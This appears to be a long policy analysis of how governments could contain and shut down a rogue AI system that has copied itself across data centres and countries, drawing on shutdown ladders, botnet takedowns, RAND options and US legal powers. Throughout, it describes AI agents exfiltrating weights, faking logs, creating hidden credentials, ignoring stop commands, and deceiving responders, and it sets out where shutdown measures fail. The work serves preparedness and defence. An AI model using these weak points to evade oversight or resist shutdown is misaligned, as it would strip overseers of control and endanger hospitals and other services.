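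The response starts in Class 0. The duty officer asks the cloud company to cut the machines off from the network, a measure approved in advance. By 3 a.m. the company has done so and copied their memory and disks. The government's experts study the copies while the developer goes through its own logs.

At 5 a.m. the experts find that the agents have sent the weights to two more cloud companies. The incident has spread beyond one facility, so the lead official moves it to Class 1. All large cloud companies receive a digital fingerprint of the model file and search for matching files. The fingerprint matches only exact copies, so the companies also look for accounts that used the same payment details or contacted the same addresses.

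One group of affected machines shares a cloud region with a hospital booking system and a payment processor. Isolating just those machines may not be enough, because the agents have obtained administrator credentials for the region. Disconnecting the whole region needs a minister's approval. The operators need 40 minutes to switch to their backups, but an agent in the Palisade tests could install a new copy on a powerful server in 30 to 60 minutes. The minister decides to block all outgoing traffic immediately except the connections that the hospitals and the payment processor need, and to disconnect the region fully once the backups are running. At 6:30 a.m. the government announces on the radio that some payments will be slow and that emergency rooms are open.

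By noon, no known copy can reach the internet, so the incident is contained. Responders keep the containment measures in place while they neutralise the threat. Over nine days they cancel stolen credentials, rebuild the affected machines from clean software and search stored backups for hidden copies of the weights. A second team repeats the search without seeing the first team's results.

Recovery begins with the hospital system, which returns in safe mode with restricted network access. Payments return two days later, and ordinary customers regain service after that. Operators monitor each service closely for several weeks and keep their backups staffed in case a copy of the AI system reappears. Investigators then give the lead agency a timeline of the response, which the agency uses to correct the plan. It might find that one cloud company's emergency number rang unanswered for an hour.

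The response in this example succeeds because every copy was on machines controlled by a cooperative company. Gruetzemacher warns that Class 1 measures depend on this assumption and that responders must check it. If the logs had shown a transfer to an unknown household device, the government could have responded correctly and still not known whether the emergency was over. The plan should also say who may declare the emergency over, on what evidence, and how long monitoring continues afterwards.

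## Who can switch off a system whose location is known, and in what order?

Even when investigators know which building an uncontrolled AI system is running in, shutting it down can be difficult. The most powerful systems run across many machines, and as Axios noted in September 2026, there is no single plug to pull. Different companies control the model, the building, the network cables and the electricity. A government usually controls none of these, so it has to know which companies to ask and what to do if they refuse.

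In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) set out six escalating steps for stopping a system in the United States. Cutting electrical power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. They assume a middling emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. They think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if the system threatened civilisation. They also concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order.

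The actors and obstacles in the table come from their paper. The two middle columns are inferences from how data centres work.

| Step | Who acts | What they must know and control | What else would stop | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer, deployer | The agent's true activity | Nothing | The system hides what it does, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection, revoked credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Every account and key the agent uses | Work that shares those accounts | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
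| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Every machine that runs it | All other services built on the model | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | Which machines to stop, and their power supply | Possibly every other tenant | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network companies, data centre operator | Every connection out of the building | All the tenants' online services | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
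| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | The site's supply lines and its own generators | Everything on site that lacks backup power | Backup power, or computing outside US jurisdiction |

Six steps may give less protection than their number suggests, because their chances of failing aren't independent when the system is working against its overseers. If they were independent, and each of the first four steps had a one-in-five chance of failing, all four would fail only about once in 600 emergencies. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons the early steps might fail: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the system has turned the monitoring and credentials against their owners, or nobody can agree in time that control has been lost. A capable system could try to bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

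### The agent in the rented data centre

In the paper's example, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm for private use. The firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space, power and network connections. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It then starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond.

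The firm is the first to run out of options, because the agent it is supposed to monitor sends it falsified logs and nothing looks wrong. OpenAI's agents had practised faking log entries, so this part of the example is fairly believable.

Revoking credentials doesn't stop the agent either, because it has been creating new ones under the firm's verified billing relationship and nobody has a complete list. The firm can cancel the credentials it knows about, and each victim can cancel those on its own systems. Doing so is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and reduces the damage, but the agent would keep some access until all of the few hundred organisations had finished.

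The developer has no further way to stop the agent at the third step. Its licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the fine-tuned agent or the hardware. The developer could terminate the licence, but the agent would keep running.

Shutting down a model works much better when the developer runs it on its own service, but it can be very imprecise. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A similar order to the developer in the Brown example could cut off every customer on the developer's own service while leaving the dangerous agent running in the rented building.

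The data centre's operator is in a much better position than the developer to switch off the agent. It controls the power and knows which racks of servers the firm rents, so it doesn't need to understand the agent or have its passwords. If the firm rented four racks out of 2,000, the operator could switch those off and leave the other 99.8% running. It might have to shut down the whole building only if the agent had spread to other tenants' machines or nobody could tell which machines it was using.

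But the operator may refuse. It has promised its customer uninterrupted service, the customer can show it normal-looking logs, and the operator might be sued if the warning turns out to be false. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route when private firms won't act voluntarily. A court order would settle the matter but take time, and a government promise to cover the operator's losses might work faster.

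The example gets past this step only if someone refuses or can't be reached. If the firm believed the warning, it could ask the operator to switch off its machines. This would stop the agent at that site, but the victims would still have to close any back doors it had left.

If the operator won't help, the government can try to cut the building's network connections from outside. It would have to reach the transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and the internet exchanges, where networks connect to each other. Large data centres are hard to isolate because they use several carriers, so that losing one doesn't take them offline. If eight companies each had an independent 95% chance of complying in time, all eight would do so only about 66% of the time, and otherwise the agent would still have a way out. Cutting off the building would also disconnect every other tenant. The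 US legal powers for ordering this are uncertain, so even cooperative carriers might wait for legal advice.

### Why cutting the power may leave the machines running

The utility is the last party that could stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine a shutdown order, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Backup power is the most straightforward of these. Data centres are designed so that when grid power fails, batteries take over immediately and generators start soon afterwards, whether the cause is a government order or an ordinary blackout.

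Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has recorded three large events of this kind since 2024. The biggest began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, with a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Wharton (2026) told PJM's operating committee in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, moved to backup power. Demand on PJM's grid fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026).

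The earlier events happened on July 10, 2024, when about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, and on February 17, 2025. Nobody had ordered the data centres to disconnect. *Incident Review Large Load Loss*, by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, describes the 2024 loss as "customer-initiated", meaning that the customers' own equipment disconnected them. Savalia (2026) reports in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the shift off the grid in 2026 took only seconds. These figures measure demand that left the grid, so they can't show that every server stayed on, but the equipment is meant to keep them on.

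The 2026 event also shows why a utility shouldn't disconnect a group of large data centres without warning the grid operator. According to PJM, grid voltage rose when a first wave of 2,970 megawatts left the grid, and that disturbance caused a second wave of data centres, totalling 1,099 megawatts, to switch to backup power. (The two waves total slightly more than the overall estimate of 3,800 megawatts.) An emergency order covering many sites could therefore disturb the power supply to customers who have nothing to do with the AI system.

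Officials can already move data centres off the grid quickly, but that does not necessarily shut them down. S&P Global reports that a federal order in July 2026 allowed data centres and other large users with backup generation to be curtailed as a last resort to prevent outages for households and others. PJM warned such users that they might have to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a similar order in October. Both orders free up electricity by putting large users on their own generators, so the computers can stay on and a rogue agent running on them might be unaffected.

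Another reason to cut the network before the power is that backup generators can keep a data centre running for hours. One in Virginia ran on diesel for nearly 24 hours, according to Edison's *Virginia Data Center Ran Diesel Generators for 24 Hours*. If the network were still connected, an agent as fast as those in the Palisade tests could make dozens of attempts to copy itself in that time, and the power cut could have alerted it to start.

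Some sites barely depend on the grid. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the data centre's expansion. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to prepare for losing grid power. Amazon rewired its Mississippi data centres after a utility said it would have to start taking them off the grid at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. A government can achieve less by cutting the grid supply to a site that has invested in staying on during shortages.

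The law is another obstacle. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (Heatmap, 2026) explains that US electricity rules weren't written for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing. Federal emergency powers over electricity exist, but the Trump administration has made news mainly by using them to keep old coal plants from retiring, a practice that *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes. A court order could take so long that the agent copies itself elsewhere first.

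Cutting grid power would still work at a small site without generators, such as an office with a few rented servers. At a large site, officials would also need to send people to stop the generators or their fuel deliveries. If the operator helps them get inside, a better option is the emergency power-off button that many computer rooms have for fires. It cuts the battery supply as well as the mains, so a technician in the right room can shut the equipment down in seconds.

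The ladder is a good guide to which measures to use first, but officials shouldn't wait for each step to fail before preparing the next. If the developer needs two hours to establish that it can't help, the operator four hours to refuse, and a court 24 hours to issue an order, trying these in sequence would take 30 hours, while starting them all together would take 24. If the operator instead agreed after four hours, the government would have lost only some of its lawyers' time.

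### What would make recall easier?

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Some of the practical work could be done before an emergency, and the rented data centre is a useful case for judging how much each measure would help.

#### A register of where models run

A register would list the sites that run the most capable models and, for each site, the operator, a person who can stop the machines, the network connections and the power supply, including generators. In the example, officials could have used it to go from the developer to the firm to the data centre without waiting for a records department.

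The United States has nothing close to this. *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data* (Sattler, 2026) finds a critical lack of data on the number, size and location of data centres. Even energy planners, who need the figures to forecast demand, can't get them. The problem is worse for sites that only run models, which Colgan and colleagues expect to be smaller and less visible than the sites that train them.

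A register would need inspectors, because registration alone wouldn't guarantee accurate entries. In New Jersey, a drone exposed 62 secretly installed gas generators at a data centre that powers Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the state imposed a $1 million fine (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine*). An official relying on the site's declared power supply would have misjudged the effect of disconnecting the site from the grid.

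Most of the cost would come from keeping the register up to date. Companies often move computing jobs between sites, so recording sites and contracts would be more practical than recording individual jobs. The register would still have gaps, because thieves would not register stolen copies and companies can have trouble finding their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI struggled to find every version of one model family on its own systems.

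The main objection to a national list of the most valuable AI sites is that it would help spies and saboteurs, and an AI system that obtained it could use it to find good hardware. Sattler notes that some owners already conceal the locations of planned data centres, citing security or competition. The government could keep the full list offline and give each duty officer access only to the entries needed for an incident, although this would slow down the first search.

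#### Shutdown terms in licences

A developer that licenses its weights could require the customer to stop the model on request, name someone who is always available to do it, and tell the data centre in advance to obey such a request. The last term would have helped most in the Brown example, because the operator could have switched off the four racks under an agreement its customer had already signed, without deciding whose account of the logs to believe.

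Such terms are easy to write and don't require a new law, but they would make the service less reliable for customers. A hospital doesn't want its supplier to be able to stop a system it depends on, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how strongly a military customer may object. A supplier could also threaten a shutdown in an argument over price. The contract could limit this by requiring a government official or an independent engineer to confirm the emergency, though that would add another phone call before the shutdown.

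A contract also can't bind anyone who hasn't signed it. Shutdown terms would be useful for models on rented or private servers, where a known customer is still legally responsible. They would do nothing about stolen weights, and a developer probably couldn't enforce them against everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

#### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers could verify who rents large amounts of computing power, much as banks verify who opens an account. This would make it harder for an AI system to rent machines under a false name and would give responders someone to call.

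It wouldn't have prevented the Brown example, though, because the agent used a real firm's verified account. A check at sign-up can't detect that a legitimate customer has lost control of its software. Providers would also have to recheck an account when its activity changed, for example if it was suddenly used to rent ten times as many chips or create hundreds of new credentials. Growing companies do these things too, so somebody would have to investigate many false alarms.

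Better records can make a shutdown less disruptive. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality in June, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving its American customers. But it would have had to check the documents of everyone who used the models, not only those who rented hardware. The main objection to such broad checks is the loss of privacy. Checking only customers who rent enough hardware to run a leading model would affect far fewer people, although an agent could respond by spreading its rentals across several providers.

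#### Stop procedures that people have tested

A stop command is of little use if the agent can ignore it. Fortune (2026) describes how an agent began mass-deleting the emails of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI agents behave. It ignored her repeated instructions to stop until she cut it off by hand. For larger systems, the stop mechanism should therefore be outside the agent's reach and act directly on the machine or the network connection.

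Gruetzemacher compares AI circuit breakers with the automatic trading halts in stock markets and the rapid shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. A data centre could have a switch for each group of racks that cuts the network first and then every source of power, including batteries and generators. Utilities could require such a switch before connecting a new site to the grid, but they could not impose this requirement on a site that generates its own electricity.

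Operators would have to test the switches on real equipment, which interrupts customers' work and sometimes breaks things. They could begin with a few racks and extend the test once they know how long it takes. Testing still seems justified, because a manager who has never used a switch may hesitate to use it in an emergency.

Some politicians want to make stop mechanisms compulsory. An August 2026 article from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, describes the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as warning shots. In Anthropic's three cases, an outside vendor had given the models internet access they shouldn't have had. A stop procedure therefore has to work even when the test environment is set up incorrectly.

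*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) opposes a kill switch on the grounds that it would itself be a security risk. This is a good objection to a remote switch, because a criminal who took control of it could shut off the system for every hospital and bank that used it. The objection is much weaker against a physical switch that needs two people in the building, but that switch can't be used when only one of them is at work, as may be the case at 3 a.m.

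#### Off-switches in chips

The most ambitious proposals would build an off switch into the hardware. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an early proposal by researchers from universities and industry, including OpenAI. They argued that AI chips are a good place to intervene because they are "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and come from a very concentrated supply chain.

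Chips could be designed to require a digital permit with an expiry date. An authority would sign each permit with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature before running. To stop a chip, the authority would refuse to renew its permit. This could work even if the data centre's operator refused to cooperate, and nobody would have to find the building.

The length of the permit determines how quickly the switch works. With permits that last a week and expire at different times, an unreachable chip would run for another three and a half days on average, and at most seven. With hourly permits, it would stop within an hour, but an hour-long failure of the permit service would stop every chip that relied on it, including those running hospital systems.

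Manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and make the check very hard to remove, because owners have physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. The redesign would not affect chips already in use until their owners replaced them. It also would not affect household devices like the TV boxes on which Anthropic's researchers ran a small model.

The strongest objection is that whoever holds the signing key, or steals it, could disable much of the world's advanced computing. Foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid American chips that Washington could turn off, and might buy from a country that offered chips without the switch. Requiring several organisations to sign a stop order would reduce the risk of abuse but make the switch slower. Given these difficulties, a government that wants to be better prepared within a year should probably start with licence terms and drills,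 which work with the hardware that companies already own.

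## What could be done about copies spread across many countries?

Licence terms and shutdown drills work only on machines that responders can find. If copies of an AI system had spread to thousands of computers in dozens of countries, the nearest precedent would be the fight against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Police and security companies have cut criminals off from millions of these computers but have had much less success removing the malware from them.

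### Removing malicious software from many machines

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 web domains and tried to contact them for new instructions, so the worm's author only had to register one of them to control the infected computers. Researchers worked out how Conficker generated the list, and the Conficker Working Group, a volunteer coalition of companies, academics and domain registries, registered or blocked the domains first.

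Conficker's author soon adapted the worm, and from April 1, 2009, a new version generated 50,000 domains a day, spread over more than 100 countries. The group fighting the worm had less than three weeks to organise a response, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Blocking the domains was sometimes difficult because national registries follow local laws, SecurityWeek reported.

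This defence had to be almost perfect. At a success rate of 99.9%, the group would have missed one domain every four days under the old version and 50 a day under the new one. In March 2009 it failed to register three domains, and the author upgraded nearly a million computers to the more dangerous version. That version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, without using domains.

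Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the coalition had achieved its main aim, which was to keep Conficker's author from controlling the botnet. But a year after the worm appeared, between five and 13 million machines still had its early versions. The coalition's chairman, Rodney Joffe, said, "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the domains, even though the attackers had abandoned the botnet by then and some countries had run national clean-up campaigns.

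In January 2021, police used the Emotet malware's own update system to disrupt it. Emotet spread through spam email and could install other malicious software, such as ransomware. Police replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a harmless file, which infected computers would download as a routine update. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the file cut the computers off from the criminals. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists authorities from eight countries as participants, and the planning took two years, according to Packet Storm's *Emotet*. The file left any other malware in place, and Emotet was spreading again by November 2021.

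PlugX was a spying tool that hackers working for the Chinese government had put on thousands of computers. French police and the security company Sekoia.io found a way to send infected computers a command that deleted the tool. The FBI tested the command to make sure it didn't disturb anything else, then obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. Between August 2024 and January 3, 2025, the agency deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The owners typically didn't know about the infection, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers.

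It's hard to say what share of the infected American computers the operation reached. The FBI had counted at least 45,000 US internet addresses in contact with the PlugX server since September 2023 (Vumetric, *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, 2025). One computer can use many addresses over time, so the operation may have reached far more than a tenth of the computers.

| | Conficker | Emotet | PlugX |
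|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 5–13 million computers after a year | About 1.6 million computers | About 4,258 US computers and networks cleaned |
| Method | Blocking the domains it contacted | Replacing its update | Sending it a delete command |
| Legal basis | Mostly voluntary cooperation | Police access to servers in their own countries | Nine US court warrants |
| Time | More than a year of blocking | Two years of planning | About five months of warrants in the US |
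| Left behind | Nearly a million infected machines after six years | Other malware that Emotet had installed | An unknown number of infected machines |

### How far the comparison with AI goes

All three operations exploited the malware's need for outside instructions. An AI agent can plan for itself, so responders may have no command server to seize and no delete command to send. Some AI systems would still have a similar weakness. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, machines too weak to run the model relied on stronger ones, so disconnecting the stronger machines would disable the weaker ones too.

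The group fighting Conficker could also estimate how many computers were still infected, because those computers kept contacting domains the group had registered. A copy of an AI system that had no need to contact anyone couldn't be counted this way.

Speed is another difference. Conficker's author took weeks to respond to defenders, whereas an AI agent might try something new within hours. The FBI removed PlugX from an average of about 30 computers and networks a day. If an AI system had the same number of copies and doubled them every three days, responders would have to remove almost 900 on the first day just to keep the total from rising. PlugX was not spreading that fast, so the FBI had time to be careful.

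An AI system should be easier to find than Conficker in one respect. Conficker avoided notice partly by using little computing power and network capacity, which a large model can't do. A hospital would probably notice if its servers suddenly spent all their time on inference. Small models would be harder to find on devices that nobody checks, such as the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment.

Joffe complained in 2009 that a law against running programs on people's computers without permission had kept scientists and governments from releasing software to disable ordinary malware. The PlugX warrants show that a court can authorise this kind of remote clean-up, but the FBI knew in advance exactly what its command would do. Nobody could be as sure about a program that had to adapt to each machine and counter an AI system.

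### Sending AI against the rogue system

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines a program of that kind and two other options: a global internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer chose options that could in theory work worldwide and that the United States might carry out quickly by itself. The paper covers only the most extreme emergencies, in which a rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. Vermeer describes the analysis as preliminary and leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

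Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue system on infected machines and delete it. Either would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two options if it worked as intended. But digital vermin would also slow down the machines' legitimate work, because they would take computing power that, for example, a hospital needs from its server.

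The main difficulty with releasing a second system against a rogue AI is keeping control of it. A government that lost control of it would have two uncontrolled systems to deal with. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as the rogue AI to compete with it, and restrictions that keep it safe could make it lose. Digital vermin could have a built-in kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

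Defenders would have an important advantage because they could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for hardware. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Governments could at least test them on isolated networks, like those researchers have used for AI worms. The tests would also show how often the hunter damaged healthy machines.

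### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies, but it wouldn't remove those copies. Vermeer considers interfering with the system that routes traffic between networks, disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchanges.

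Each approach has a serious weakness. To stop the routing, the US government would have to control nearly all of the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. The directory looks easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. But many networks keep their own copies of the directory, and an AI system could use numerical addresses directly, since the directory exists mainly for people's convenience. Physical disconnection would involve more than 1,000 exchanges, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and many private links. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection is impossible in any useful amount of time.

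Shutting down the internet would do enormous damage to everyone else, because payments, industrial control systems, traffic control, public safety and military operations depend on it. The people trying to remove the rogue AI would also have to coordinate without it.

A partial network shutdown might still be useful. Gruetzemacher points out that a network can be disrupted without shutting it down completely, though the AI system would probably continue to spread. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Sending it takes 72 minutes at 100 megabits a second but five days at one megabit a second. Slow connections would therefore hold back new copies much more than short messages between existing ones. Compressing the file would reduce this benefit, and a copy could also download a public model from a nearby machine instead of sending its own weights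 abroad.

### An electromagnetic pulse

Some players in RAND's exercise on rogue agents suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the version Vermeer examines, the United States would detonate nuclear weapons in space to create pulses that damage electronics on the ground. The pulses could cover a wide area, so no one would need to find each copy.

Nobody knows how well an electromagnetic pulse would work. Its effect on a device depends on the device's wiring and protection and on the building around it. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the pulse's strength about tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Each detonation would also produce a strong pulse over only a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about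 150.

The detonations could cause catastrophic damage to the power grid even if the computers survived, and people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting power to specific targets would be better if any were known.

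Vermeer also considers combining the options, starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. Starting with the tools makes sense because they need working networks to reach infected machines, but it also leaves those networks open to the rogue AI. Vermeer doubts that even a combination would be enough, and concludes that governments should prepare joint action with partners before a crisis and put great weight on preventing one.

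### Why containment isn't enough

Even a successful internet shutdown would have to end eventually, and Gruetzemacher says that ending it before neutralising the threat "resets the clock". If responders had removed 99% of 10,000 copies, and the remaining 100 doubled every three days after the networks came back, there would be 10,000 again in about 20 days.

The Conficker worm was contained but not neutralised. Because machines remained infected, the Conficker Working Group had to keep blocking domains every day. Volunteers burned out, and some national registries stopped cooperating. When the Rendon Group asked interviewees what they would tell themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. Blocking domains was fairly cheap and hardly affected the public, whereas few governments could keep hospitals and banks on restricted networks for years.

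To neutralise the copies, responders would have to find each infected machine, disconnect it, reinstall clean software and fix the weakness that let the system in. They would also have to check anything that had been connected to the machine. The Conficker worm spread on USB drives, so people who backed up their files to a drive before cleaning a computer could reinfect it when they plugged the drive back in. Hospitals reinfected medical equipment this way. An AI system could also hide in backups, and a saved copy of its model file could be used to run it again.

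Copies that are still running may resist removal. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could try to deceive or persuade the people removing it, perhaps with the same methods that helped it escape. Responders should therefore avoid conversations with it where they can, such as when they only need to wipe a disk.

Governments could also restore services in stages. If officials had cut electricity to contain a system, they could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on. Surviving copies could then run but not coordinate, and local teams could search for them. Gruetzemacher also considers leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely, such as keeping household devices offline after power returns. This could keep a surviving system contained, but the system would have a strong incentive to stay inactive until people grew tired of the restrictions.

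Gruetzemacher thinks Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would be more useful at this stage than during containment. It can't immediately cut off the infrastructure that a rogue system depends on, but it could search machines after other measures had slowed that system down. Responders would also have more time to supervise it. Proving that it had found every copy would be difficult, since a search that finds nothing may have missed the last copies.

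### Making infrastructure resilient in advance

Since none of these responses is reliable, some researchers want to make infrastructure harder to attack before an emergency. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be limited by computation, information theory and physics. Defenders could build on those limits instead of trying to outsmart the system. For example, no program, however clever, can close a switch that has no electronic connection and needs a person to turn it.

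Gruetzemacher builds on this idea by proposing that engineers look for attacks that are sure to succeed and block as many as possible. For example, restarting a power station after an emergency shutdown could require two people to prove their identity in person. An AI system would then have to rely on attacks that could fail and alert people, such as persuading an employee to help. Governments could also monitor equipment used to engineer dangerous pathogens. Gruetzemacher suggests asking experts to list every condition needed for people to regain control, but admits that it's unclear which organisation could manage such a project.

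The objection is that a far more capable system would find something the engineers had missed. Physics limits what an attack can do, but it doesn't guarantee that people have built or used a safeguard correctly. An administrator could give away the key to an unbreakable code, and a persuasive superintelligence could try thousands of administrators at once. Nobody can test a defence against such a system in advance. Vermeer and Heitzenrater were responding to the view in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no tool could reliably prevent disaster. Their point about physical limits shows that a superintelligence wouldn't be all-powerful, but it doesn't show that today's power grids and hospitals could withstand one.

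Organisations are also slow to install the defences they already have. About a month before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, when the worm had been spreading for over a month. Many users of pirated copies of Windows avoided or couldn't install updates. A plan to secure the world's infrastructure would depend on users like these and on small utilities with no security staff.

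Incomplete hardening would still help against a weaker system. If a worm's growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable devices it can find, fixing half of them would lengthen a doubling time of three days to six. After 30 days, one copy would have become 32 instead of about 1,000, and responders would have a realistic chance of finding 32. So the objection is a strong argument against relying on hardening to stop a superintelligence, but it's a poor reason to leave ordinary systems insecure, especially when the same repairs also keep out criminals.

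*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* also argues that a society that could withstand a superintelligence trying to do harm would be protected whether the system had escaped or a hostile government was directing it. Even openly published AI would then no longer threaten human survival. Aligning one company's model wouldn't achieve that, because somebody else could still build or modify a dangerous one.

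### What remains once the weights are public

Since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, responders would have to focus on the copies doing harm. Searching cloud servers for the model file would also find companies and students using it lawfully, and shutting all of them down could do more damage than the rogue copies. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a machine that is launching attacks or a customer who can't explain what its agents are doing. Cloud companies could then close specific accounts, and internet providers could disconnect specific devices. Both would need agreed contacts in advance. Members of the group that fought the Conficker worm thought their communication with internet providers had been poorly coordinated.

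The largest open models still need powerful servers, so limiting access to such servers would slow them down. This would do little against a small model on household devices, where the standard defences against worms would help most, along with replacing devices that no longer get security updates. These measures work whether the weights are public or secret.

Public weights give responders one advantage: they can study the same model they are fighting. They could run it on an isolated network to see which machines it attacks, what traces it leaves and which inputs confuse it. A hunter/killer AI could also practise against it. With a stolen closed model, responders would first need the developer's cooperation or a captured copy. The advantage would shrink if someone had retrained the rogue version, since it might no longer behave like the public one.

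A contingency plan for an open-weight model should therefore treat the emergency as over once responders are removing harmful copies faster than new ones appear and essential services can run safely while copies remain. This is more realistic than waiting for the last copy to disappear. Officials would have to keep checking that both conditions held for as long as the model could break into the machines people were using.

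## What power does the United States government have to order a shutdown?

No US statute gives officials a general power to shut down an AI system. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules, which Congress wrote for other purposes, to get Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. This worked because Anthropic obeyed and could cut off access itself. A bill now before Congress would create a dedicated shutdown power, but that power would also depend on a company that can stop the system.

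### Emergency powers written for other purposes

LawAI's 2024 legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government would need a new law to track and license advanced AI. Some of the existing powers it covers could still help in an emergency, because stopping one dangerous system is a much smaller job than licensing an industry.

| Power | What officials can do | Main difficulty |
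|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606 | Close radio stations in a national emergency, and wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war | Data centres mostly connect by cable, so officials would need a war or the threat of one |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information, put government contracts first, allocate resources | Presidents have used it to increase production, not to stop it |
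| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners receive a technology | They restrict who gets a technology, not whether it runs |
| Federal Power Act | Order emergency changes to the electricity supply | The powers exist to keep the grid working |
| Court orders and warrants | Make a named party act, or seize equipment | Officials need evidence and a legal claim |

LawAI ranks the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the more promising options and the Communications Act among the less promising ones. Both depend on who is behind the emergency, so government lawyers, like the players in RAND's exercise, would need to know this. If officials suspected a Chinese cyberattack, the president could plausibly declare a foreign economic emergency or proclaim a threat of war. Much of the legal basis for those orders would disappear if the attacker turned out to be an American company's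 runaway agent.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president broad authority over private industry for national defence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used it to speed up the production of masks and ventilators. LawAI describes how the government could use the act against dangerous AI by ordering companies to put other work ahead of developing certain models, a use it calls "unprecedentedly aggressive".

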